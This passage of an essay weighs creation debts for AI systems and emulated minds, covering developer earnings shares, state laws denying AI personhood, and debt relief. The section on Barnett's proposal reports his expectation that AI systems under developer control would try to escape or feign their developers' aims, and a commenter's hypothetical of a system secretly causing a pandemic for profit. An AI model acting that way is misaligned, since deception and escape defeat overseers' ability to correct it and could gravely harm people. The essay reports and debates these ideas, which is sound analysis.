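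The rate also has to apply to profit rather than revenue. Salib spoke of a share of revenue, but a system would have to pay for its computing out of that revenue too. Suppose a job pays $100 and costs the system $88. The job makes a $12 profit, but a 15 per cent share of revenue would take $15, so the system would turn it down. A 15 per cent share of profit would take $1.80, and the system would accept the job. This matters most where competition has pushed wages close to running costs, because a revenue share could then stop systems from taking most jobs.

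A low cap is fairer than a high one and also gives the system more reason to work. If a system is sure to reach the cap, earning an extra dollar means it finishes paying sooner but doesn't increase the total it pays. If the cap is so high that the system will never reach it, the developer's share is a permanent tax on its work.

Russia's freed serfs had to pay for their release too. The state paid landlords most of the price of the land the peasants received, and the peasants had to repay the state 6 per cent of that sum each year for 49 years. In total, this came to nearly three times the original sum. Villages were usually liable for the payments as a group, which gave them a reason to stop members from leaving. The government cancelled the remaining payments from 1907. The gains after 1861 therefore show that freedom can raise output even when people start with a heavy debt, though the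 debt also limited the peasants' freedom.

### One training run and a million debtors

Companies rarely publish their training costs, so estimates are rough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million.

As with a brain scan, each instance's equal share of the cost shrinks as the number of instances grows. For a $500 million training run, each share is $5,000 with 100,000 instances and $500 with a million. If the developer starts another 900,000 instances after the first 100,000 have paid in full, how the cost is divided depends on which rule the developer follows.

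| Rule | Each of the first 100,000 pays | Each of the next 900,000 pays | Developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same charge for everyone | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5 billion |
| Payments stop when the cost is recovered | $5,000 | Nothing | $500 million |
| Equal shares, with refunds | $500 | $500 | $500 million |

Refunds would cost the developer nothing, because the $450 million it would owe the first 100,000 instances ($4,500 each) equals what the newcomers pay in. But the developer may have shut down some of the early instances by then, and it should not be able to keep their refunds. It could put that money into a fund for the instances still running, though this would not help the ones it had shut down.

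If the claim rests on the cost of training, payment has to stop once the developer has recovered that cost with a normal return. Here the invention itself would be paying, whereas a patent holder is paid by customers who want the product. That difference weakens any argument that developers should be able to earn far more than they spent, as inventors can from a patent. The developer should also deduct what it earned from the system before the system gained any rights. If it had made $300 million in profit by selling access, only $200 million of the $500 million would remain.

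How much a system cost to create is debatable. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than final training runs for the models it sold. Charging a system for all the research behind it could make the bill ten times as large, and the system had no say in any of that spending.

A developer could also charge several versions of a system for the same training. Salib imagined a company releasing five increasingly capable versions from one training run. If each stage cost $100 million, the first version would have cost $100 million to make, the second $200 million and the fifth $500 million. If the company billed each version for its full cost, it would charge $1.5 billion in total for a run that cost $500 million. It would also have a reason to steer customers towards the newest version, because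 the older ones might already have paid off their debts.

The law would have to decide who the debtor is before it could apply any of these rules. Filan suggested several possibilities, including that each new conversation with a model might count as a separate AI. If a $500 million training run led to a billion conversations, each would then owe 50 cents, and most would end before they could earn anything. At the other extreme, all instances of a model could be one legal person with one account and one debt. The developer could then charge for the training only once, and no refunds would be needed.

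Salib did not think there was a true answer. He would draw the boundaries wherever contracts were easiest to track and group instances with similar goals, much as the law treats a company of thousands of people as one party. Filan added that instances unable to communicate should perhaps be separate, since neither could plan for the other's promises. Sharing a single debt would also create the Russian village's problem, because if one instance left to work for itself, the others would have to cover its payments, so they might try to stop it.

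### What the law says now

Under present law, an AI system is property and has no rights or duties, so it cannot own wages or owe money. A company that recorded the training cost as its model's debt would only be changing its own accounts. If a system earns $100 and costs $60 to run, its developer keeps $40 today. Under Salib's sketch, the developer would get $15 or $20, and the system would pay its own running costs.

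That helps to explain Filan's worry that AI rights would in practice stop companies from building such systems. Salib agreed that companies would find it very hard to profit if AIs had rights and developers received no payment, and that they might move abroad or avoid building systems with goals of their own. Giving developers a share of the earnings would reduce the problem, but companies would still earn more in a country that treated the systems as property.

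Several American states have passed or considered laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). These laws prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. LegiPlex's bill tracker, *Oklahoma House Bill HB3546* (2026), showed no action after a referral on 1 April. Tennessee's governor signed another such bill in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

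Ohio's House Bill 469 would affect a creation debt most directly. It would bar AI systems from owning property or managing bank accounts, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*, so a system would have nothing to pay from. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws close the question permanently while research continues. A later legislature could repeal them, but until then state officials could not help a system seeking recognition. Lawmakers were thinking mainly of chatbots, and it is unclear how a court would apply the bans to an emulation of a human brain.

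The sponsors' main concern is blame. Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He feared that the maker of a self-driving car could otherwise blame a crash on the software. California took a narrower approach in 2025 with Assembly Bill 316, which stops developers from defending themselves in court by claiming that an AI caused harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). The law addresses blame without settling whether an AI could ever own anything.

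### Barnett's case for economic freedom

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, supports similar rights in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects that systems with goals of their own will appear before any system is strong enough to take over the world. Because their developers could change them or shut them down at any time, he thinks these systems would try to escape or pretend to share their developers' aims. If they could own themselves and their earnings, they would have less reason to hide their goals and could bargain openly. He would also keep some technical controls.

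Barnett adds that freedom would cost little if developers succeeded in making systems that shared human goals, because those systems could give their income to humans. This would leave a loophole in any law that limited a developer to 15 per cent of a system's earnings, since the developer could train the system to want to donate the other 85 per cent to the company. The system would be legally free, but the company would still receive everything it earned. Barnett does not propose a payment to developers. It is hard to see how a system that really owns itself could owe a payment it never agreed to.

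A commenter on Barnett's post objected that a system with different goals would look for ways around any legal limit. If it could not own property, for example, it would try to get some anyway. Barnett replied that a system of roughly human ability that only wanted to make paper clips would end up with more of them by buying or making them openly than by stealing and risking being switched off. The commenter responded that a system with property might still secretly release a pandemic if it expected to profit, even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Barnett's answer is convincing where police would probably catch the system, but much less so where the system can expect to get away with a crime.

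Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI, opposes any legal personhood for AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) points out that a company can copy a system overnight into millions of near-identical versions with the same interests. A company could also set up an AI as a legal person, have it take risks the company would not take itself, and let it fail if they went badly. An earnings share would make this worse, because the developer would profit while the risky business did well and lose only its future share if the business collapsed. One remedy would be to keep the developer liable for harm for as long as it receives payments. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered American voters wanted AI always to be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for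 rights.

Readers have also worried that AI systems with property rights would soon own everything, as one did in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The reply there was that even if AI systems are better at every job, their time may be so valuable that they hire humans to do the less profitable ones. That would preserve some human work but would not guarantee humans a large part of the wealth. Giving developers a share of their systems' earnings would not spread the wealth widely either, because the money would go to investors. Salib and Goldstein would rely on taxes to spread it.

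### Servitude, or a royalty on a machine?

Paying developers a share of earnings could also amount to servitude. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A system that can refuse work, choose its customers and move to another host is not a servant in the ordinary sense, even if it pays 15 per cent of its profit. But these freedoms, like the right to quit under peonage law, would be of little use to a system trained to work every hour and not to care about the money it keeps.

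The opposite objection is that AI systems may not be capable of being wronged. Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, thinks most people should agree that if an AI is like a rock, how we treat it doesn't matter morally. The developer's share would then be like a royalty on a machine, and a hundredfold return wouldn't be unjust to the system, though it might still slow trade.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. It defines the systems by what they can do, and Salib and Goldstein point out that companies already own property without being conscious. This makes the rights easier to defend while nobody knows whether AI systems have feelings, but it also means that the rate and the cap are set to suit humans. If the systems have interests, lawmakers would also have to decide what the developer could fairly charge them.

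## When an indebted digital mind cannot pay

Suppose the contract lawyer's copy from the earlier example owes 30,000 at 10 per cent interest, and its wage has fallen from 20,000 a year to 18,000. It works full time and has no savings. After its minimum of 15,000, it has 3,000 a year left for the lender, which covers only the interest, so the debt never shrinks.

### Limits on taking wages

English law once let a creditor have a debtor who could not pay locked up. Baird (2006), in *Discharge, Waiver, and the Behavioral Undercurrents of Debtor-Creditor Law*, quotes Sir Robert Hyde, a judge who held that neither the creditor nor the sheriff had to feed a prisoner for debt. If nobody else would feed him, Hyde said, "let him die in the name of God". Prison pressured debtors who were hiding money and relatives who might pay, but it also stopped honest debtors from earning. Most American states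 abolished imprisonment for ordinary debts during the nineteenth century. England did so in 1869, with exceptions mainly for people who could pay but refused.

A creditor today can ask a court to garnish a debtor's wages, which means ordering the employer to send part of each paycheck to the creditor. According to the US Department of Labor's *Wage Garnishment Protections of the Consumer Credit Protection Act (CCPA)* (2024), an ordinary creditor may take a quarter of a worker's weekly pay after tax, or whatever she earns above 30 times the federal minimum hourly wage, whichever is less. The minimum wage is $7.25, so the creditor cannot take the first $217.50 a week, or $11,310 a year.

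If the copy's figures are in dollars, the lender could take 4,500 of its 18,000 a year. That would clear the debt in about eleven and a half years, but leave the copy 1,500 a year short of the 15,000 it needs. A 25 per cent cap protects this copy only if it earns at least 20,000, so the cap needs to be combined with a floor, an amount of income that the lender cannot take. The American floor is too low because it is based on the minimum wage, which has not risen since 2009, rather than on the debtor's needs. A debtor can also subtract only what the law requires, such as tax, so a copy could not subtract its server rent.

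Germany's floor is higher and rises each year with living costs, according to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Das sind die aktuellen Pfändungsfreigrenzen*. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Änderung der Pfändungsfreigrenzen nach § 850c ZPO zum 01.07.2026* (2026) puts it at 1,587.40 euros a month from July 2026, or about 19,050 a year. A copy that earned 18,000 euros would keep all of it. Under the rates in *Pfändungstabelle für Arbeitseinkommen*, a creditor takes about 70 cents of each euro just above the floor if the debtor has no dependants. The debtor still gains from a pay rise, but the copy would gain nothing if its lender took everything above 15,000.

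Collectors may take up to 15 per cent of a worker's pay for a defaulted US federal student loan. In England, student borrowers who began their courses in or after August 2023 repay 9 per cent of what they earn above £25,000. The table applies each rule to the copy's wage of 18,000 in the local currency and keeps the interest rate on its debt at 10 per cent.

| Rule | Taken each year | Left for the copy | Debt in the first year |
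|---|---|---|---|
| US ordinary debt | 4,500 | 13,500 | falls by 1,500 |
| US federal student loan in default | 2,700 | 15,300 | grows by 300 |
| German ordinary debt | nothing | 18,000 | grows by 3,000 |
| English student loan | nothing | 18,000 | grows by 3,000 |
| Everything above 15,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | unchanged |

The four rules that leave the copy enough to live on do not reduce its debt, so ending the debt requires another rule.

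In the US Code's *Restrictions on Garnishment*, Congress gives two main reasons for limiting what creditors may take: unrestricted garnishment encourages predatory loans, and it often causes workers to lose their jobs. The concern about predatory loans applies strongly to digital minds, because a lender that could take a copy's entire surplus and some of its running costs would have less reason to check beforehand whether the copy could afford the loan.

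### The machine as exempt property

The law also protects some possessions from creditors. Baird lists clothes, tools of the trade, basic household goods, a wedding ring and the family home. New York's list has included a sewing machine, food for sixty days and a watch worth up to $35. The machine a copy runs on seems an obvious addition, since it is the copy's home, main tool and body.

However, American law makes an exception for a lender whose loan paid for the item. A shop can take back a stereo if the buyer stops paying, because she should not keep what she has not paid for. A creation loan pays for the machine the copy needs to live, so the lender could take that machine if the copy stopped paying.

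A court could award the lender the machine's current value and let the copy keep running on it. If the price of a brain and body has halved since the loan began, the lender would get at most 15,000 by taking and selling the machine. If the court cut the debt to 15,000, the copy could pay it off in a little over seven years at the same 3,000 a year. American bankruptcy law already lets some debtors keep an item by paying what it is now worth.

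Most lenders can take a wedding ring as security only if the borrower hands it over, as she would to a pawnbroker. Baird thinks this rule is useful because nobody takes off a wedding ring without stopping to think. The same rule could not work for a copy's brain, because the copy cannot hand it over and keep working. If the original signs the pledge, she is putting the copy's brain at risk rather than her own.

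### Discharge, and why nobody can waive it in advance

Bankruptcy can end a debt altogether. The debtor gives up any non-exempt property, and the court discharges most of her old debts, so she keeps her future wages. Parliament introduced discharge in 1705 for the benefit of creditors. It applied only to merchants, who could escape their debts if they revealed all their property and could be hanged if they hid it. Creditors lost little, because they could never have collected most of the debts they gave up.

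By the 1760s the jurist William Blackstone was defending discharge as fair to the debtor. He argued that a merchant has to borrow to trade and is not at fault if he loses a ship in a storm. He had no such sympathy for a gentleman who borrowed more than he could repay. The copy is like the merchant, since its wage fell through no fault of its own. It has a further excuse, because unlike the merchant it did not decide to borrow.

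A borrower in the United States cannot waive her right to a discharge when she takes out a loan. Baird explains that people underestimate the chance of hard times because each misfortune is unlikely, even though the chance that at least one will happen is much higher. If a borrower faces ten independent risks of 5 per cent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40 per cent. If lenders could ask for a waiver, many borrowers would sign it too readily.

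In 1933 a federal court in New York refused to enforce a loan clause in which the borrower promised not to plead a discharge in bankruptcy. According to *Waiving (some Of) Your Bankruptcy Rights Before You File*, the court reasoned that such clauses would in practice nullify the Bankruptcy Act. In *Tamasco v. Nicholls* (2010), the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York applied the same principle to a couple who had fallen behind on the rent for a rug showroom. They had agreed in a settlement with their landlord that bankruptcy would not cancel the debt, but the court refused to enforce that agreement. If a borrower cannot waive her own discharge, she should not be able to waive the discharge of a digital copy of herself.

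Student loans are harder to escape through bankruptcy. An American borrower usually has to prove that repayment would cause "undue hardship", which most courts take to mean that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will probably last, and that she has tried to pay. Congress feared that graduates would file for bankruptcy just after leaving university, when they owned little but had their best earning years ahead. A lender could have the same worry about a copy that filed on the day it was created. But the original rule, from 1976, blocked discharge only for the first five years. A similar delay would prevent a copy from shedding its debt immediately, but would still let it do so later if it had no hope of paying.

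### Ten years or immediate relief

The British government writes off whatever remains of a student loan after a set period, now 40 years for new students in England, so the debt ends without a bankruptcy. A creation loan could have a shorter limit. The next table compares several ways to end the copy's debt, using 10 per cent interest to work out what its payments are worth to the lender today.

| Rule | Copy pays | Value to the lender today | Copy keeps above its minimum over ten years |
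|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 3,000 a year forever | 30,000 | nothing |
| Write-off after ten years | 3,000 a year for ten years | about 18,400 | nothing |
| Debt cut to the machine's value | 3,000 a year for about 7.3 years | 15,000 | about 8,200 |
| Immediate discharge | nothing | nothing | 30,000 |

Without debt relief, the lender loses nothing, because payments of 3,000 a year forever are worth exactly the 30,000 it lent. The lender therefore has no financial reason to end the debt, and the copy bears the whole loss from the fall in wages.

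Immediate discharge might be much less generous in practice than it looks. It cancels the copy's duty to pay, but the lender usually keeps its claim on the machine. If the lender took the machine back, the copy would have to borrow 15,000 for another one, which would leave it about as well off as if the court had cut its debt to 15,000.

The main argument for waiting is that wages might recover. If lawyers' pay rose to 25,000 the next year, the copy could repay everything in under four years, and an immediate discharge would have needlessly cost the lender 30,000. But if the wage stays at 18,000, the copy lives on its minimum for ten years and ends with no savings. A court could let the copy keep part of its surplus, as German debtors do, and end the debt early once a recovery looked unlikely.

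The write-off rule also needs to define which time counts toward the ten years. A pause that the copy chose should not count, because the copy could otherwise pause itself for a decade and wake up debt-free, having paid nothing. But if pauses imposed by the lender didn't count either, the lender could postpone the write-off forever, so those should be included.

### Orders to work

The copy still has its skills, so the lender might ask a court to make it work for a particular employer, but courts in England and the United States do not order people to perform personal services. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the opera singer Johanna Wagner had promised to sing only at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months, then accepted a better offer from a rival. The judge forbade her to sing for the rival but said he could not make her sing for Lumley.

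One practical reason for the rule is that a judge cannot easily tell whether a reluctant soprano is doing her best. A court could supervise a digital lawyer more closely by comparing its work with that of identical copies, but the objection to compelled work would remain, as it does in peonage law. Even an order like the one against Wagner could be too harsh for a copy. Wagner could live for three months without singing, but a copy that could not work elsewhere might be unable to pay for its machine. American courts generally refuse such orders if they would leave a worker with no reasonable way to earn a living.

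### Slowing and pausing

A lender that controls the machine has other options that creditors never had with human debtors, such as running the copy more slowly. At half speed, even if all its costs halved along with its wage, this copy would have only 1,500 a year left to pay 3,000 in interest, so its debt would start to grow. Slowing down can also make a copy's savings last longer, so the copy should decide whether to do it.

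The *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* jokingly advises anyone who keeps losing to LoadBear at video games to slow him down until the results improve. A creditor could just as easily slow down a debtor as punishment.

Slowing a debtor against its will resembles a mild form of imprisonment. Its friends and colleagues move on without it, but unlike a prisoner, it does not sit through the missing years or use up its own life on them. Hanson suggested in 1994 that uploads might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and a slowed upload would reach that limit later in calendar time.

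A pause is closer to ordinary imprisonment, because the copy cannot work, speak to anyone or ask a court for help. If interest on a debt of 30,000 keeps running at 10 per cent, a copy that wakes up after ten years will owe about 77,800 and need to pay 7,780 a year just to stop the debt from growing. If the lender freezes the interest, as the LoadBear licence recommends, the copy will still owe 30,000.

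A lender that objects to losing ten years' return on its money can rent the machine to another mind during the pause. If it also charged the paused copy interest, it would collect twice for the same hardware.

Pausing could be a reasonable last resort for a copy that cannot cover its running costs, if an independent body holds the file and someone has set a date to wake it. The date is needed because a copy paused indefinitely has no more future than a deleted one.

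### Deletion and return to an earlier state

Deletion is equivalent to death, at least for a copy with no recent backup. It gives the lender almost nothing that a pause wouldn't. In DataPacRat's story, the storage to keep LoadBear's mind costs about $200, while the memory to run it costs $20,000, so a lender that wants its machine back can cheaply save the mind first. Deletion benefits the lender mainly because the threat of it frightens debtors into paying.

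Hanson expects that minds will come to take this kind of death more lightly. He imagines uploads who make a copy for a risky venture, knowing that it will probably run out of money and lose its brain and body. Some would think this not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. He expects selection to favour uploads who think this way. The comparison may fit a day-old copy whose original is still alive, but this lawyer has lived for years since it was copied, and no other copy remembers those years.

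A lender could also return the copy to an earlier state, perhaps one from before it grew tired or started to complain. The LoadBear FAQ describes this as roughly equivalent to deleting the running copy. How much the copy loses depends on how far back the lender goes. Losing a single afternoon might be like a blackout, while losing ten years would be more like dying and being replaced by a younger person with the same name.

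As with an indenture, a lender could restore the mind to its first-day state and collect the same years of payments twice. The restored mind would have no reason to suspect this, because the debt is still 30,000 after ten years of payments, the same as on the first day. Hanson also pointed out that someone could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence. If the torturer then restored the upload to an earlier state, there would be no witness either.

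### Taking the file

Taking back the machine is ordinary repossession if the copy can first move its file to another host. A copy with nowhere to go would be like an evicted tenant who cannot survive outdoors. Taking the file is different because the lender would then hold the debtor itself.

Baird explains that lenders like security that means a great deal to the borrower, such as an heirloom, because the borrower will try hard to keep it. But he also cites the law professor Robert Scott's view that such a hostage "should constrain the debtor, but not tempt the creditor" to sell it. A family photograph is worth too little to tempt a lender, but the file of a digital mind trained as a lawyer might. It could be worth far more than 30,000, since a buyer could run it as many times as he liked.

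A lender that sells a repossessed car must return anything it receives beyond the debt. This rule would not protect a copy whose file was sold to a stranger. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into working as slaves, and a lender's sale could have the same result. Creditors should therefore be able to claim the machine or its value, but never the file.

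### Making a second copy to pay

At current prices, a lender would achieve nothing by starting a second copy from the debtor's file and having both work off the loan. The second copy would need its own machine for 30,000, so the two would owe 60,000, and the 6,000 a year they paid between them would only cover the interest.

If a machine now costs 15,000, the plan works. Together the two copies owe 45,000 and can clear it in about fourteen and a half years. But the second copy could have paid for its own machine in a little over seven years. It would spend the other seven working off a debt that existed before it did, much like a child who inherits a debt at a brick kiln.

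An indebted digital mind might make a second copy of itself and split the debt with it. A court should let the second copy owe at most the price of the machine it runs on, and only if it agrees after it starts running. This should apply even though the second copy remembers being in debt and may have wanted help, because otherwise the first copy could shift half its debt onto someone who could not refuse.

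### Charging sibling copies

Hanson proposed that a lender could either refuse credit to any upload if another copy in its family had defaulted on purpose, or lend to the family as a whole.

The threat to refuse credit is meant for copies that could pay but choose not to. This copy would pay if it could, so on Hanson's terms its siblings should still be able to borrow. But lenders may find it hard to tell whether a copy is unable or unwilling to pay. Even a lender who did not want to punish anyone would learn from the default that lawyers with this mind can no longer afford such loans, and would probably charge its siblings more.

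A loan to the whole family works like insurance. Suppose 100 sibling copies work as lawyers, and each has borrowed 30,000 and must pay about 4,880 a year for ten years. If 99 earn 20,000 and one earns 18,000, the lower earner can pay only 3,000 without falling below the minimum, and the others can cover the rest by paying about 19 more each. They could cover the shortfalls of about five such siblings before everyone fell below the minimum. If all lawyers' wages fell together, they couldn't cover any.

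In a note, Hanson says that holding every copy responsible for what any of them does is "viable, though perhaps not optimal", and suggests that families could buy insurance against one another's fines. They could insure against one another's debts too. Whether sharing a debt is fair depends largely on whether the siblings agreed to it. A sibling who agreed in return for cheaper loans is like someone who guarantees a brother's mortgage, while one whom the law charges only because they share an original is closer to a child who inherits a debt.

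Discharge would protect the copy from some of this pressure. CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* explains that, after a discharge, a creditor may not pursue the debtor even "indirectly through friends, relatives, or employers". That should stop a lender from threatening the copy's siblings to make it pay. But a sibling who had signed as a guarantor would still owe the money.

### Who should bear the loss

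Lenders have a serious argument against all these protections, which is that they must charge more interest if they recover less from borrowers who default. Suppose one borrower in five will default on a one-year loan, and a lender needs an average return of 10 per cent. The lender has to charge 25 per cent interest if it recovers half of what it lent to those who default, and 37.5 per cent if it recovers nothing.

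Higher interest also means fewer copies. On a ten-year loan of 30,000, a rise from 10 to 15 per cent adds about 1,100 to the yearly payment. Creators would then stop making new lawyers when the wage fell to about 21,000, instead of 19,900. Some minds that would have been glad to exist would never be created, and a strict lender could fairly say that its harshness kept interest low enough for them to exist.

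But with fewer copies competing for the same work, each would earn more, and the minds that nobody created would not be left in poverty. Lenders also have much more control over the risk than copies do, because a lender can study the market before it lends, whereas a copy wakes up already in debt. A lender that finances thousands of lawyers may even cause the fall in wages that leaves them unable to repay.

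A creator can also insure against such a fall. With a write-off after ten years, the lender in the example loses about 11,600 on this copy. If one copy in five led to the same loss, insurance would cost about 2,300 per copy before the insurer's own expenses, or less than 8 per cent of the loan. Even if the creator added the whole premium to each copy's debt, every copy would owe only a little more, and any remaining debt would still be written off after ten years.

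Insurance is harder to provide when everyone in a trade loses income at the same time. The insurer would need to cover many trades, or own shares in businesses that profit when legal work becomes cheap. A small cooperative that has put all its savings into one new member could do neither, so it would have to buy cover from a larger insurer.

These arguments do not apply to a copy that cheats. A copy that hid its wages in a sibling's account should lose its right to a discharge, as a dishonest human debtor can. Courts would need the power to inspect both copies' accounts, but that would not justify searching either copy's memories.

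The creator may also run out of money. The LoadBear licence requires a bankrupt creator to free any copy it can no longer afford to run. The FAQ acknowledges that a creator who is also an em, and can afford to run only itself or the copy, will probably save itself. If the copy runs on the creator's hardware, someone else should have its file before the creator runs out of money.

Discharging the debt cannot help a copy whose wage falls to 14,000, because it would still be unable to meet its minimum of 15,000. LoadBear advises workers who lose their jobs to his copies to campaign for a guaranteed basic income, and a copy in this position would need one too. Without one, the creator could at least have paid for the copy's storage in advance.
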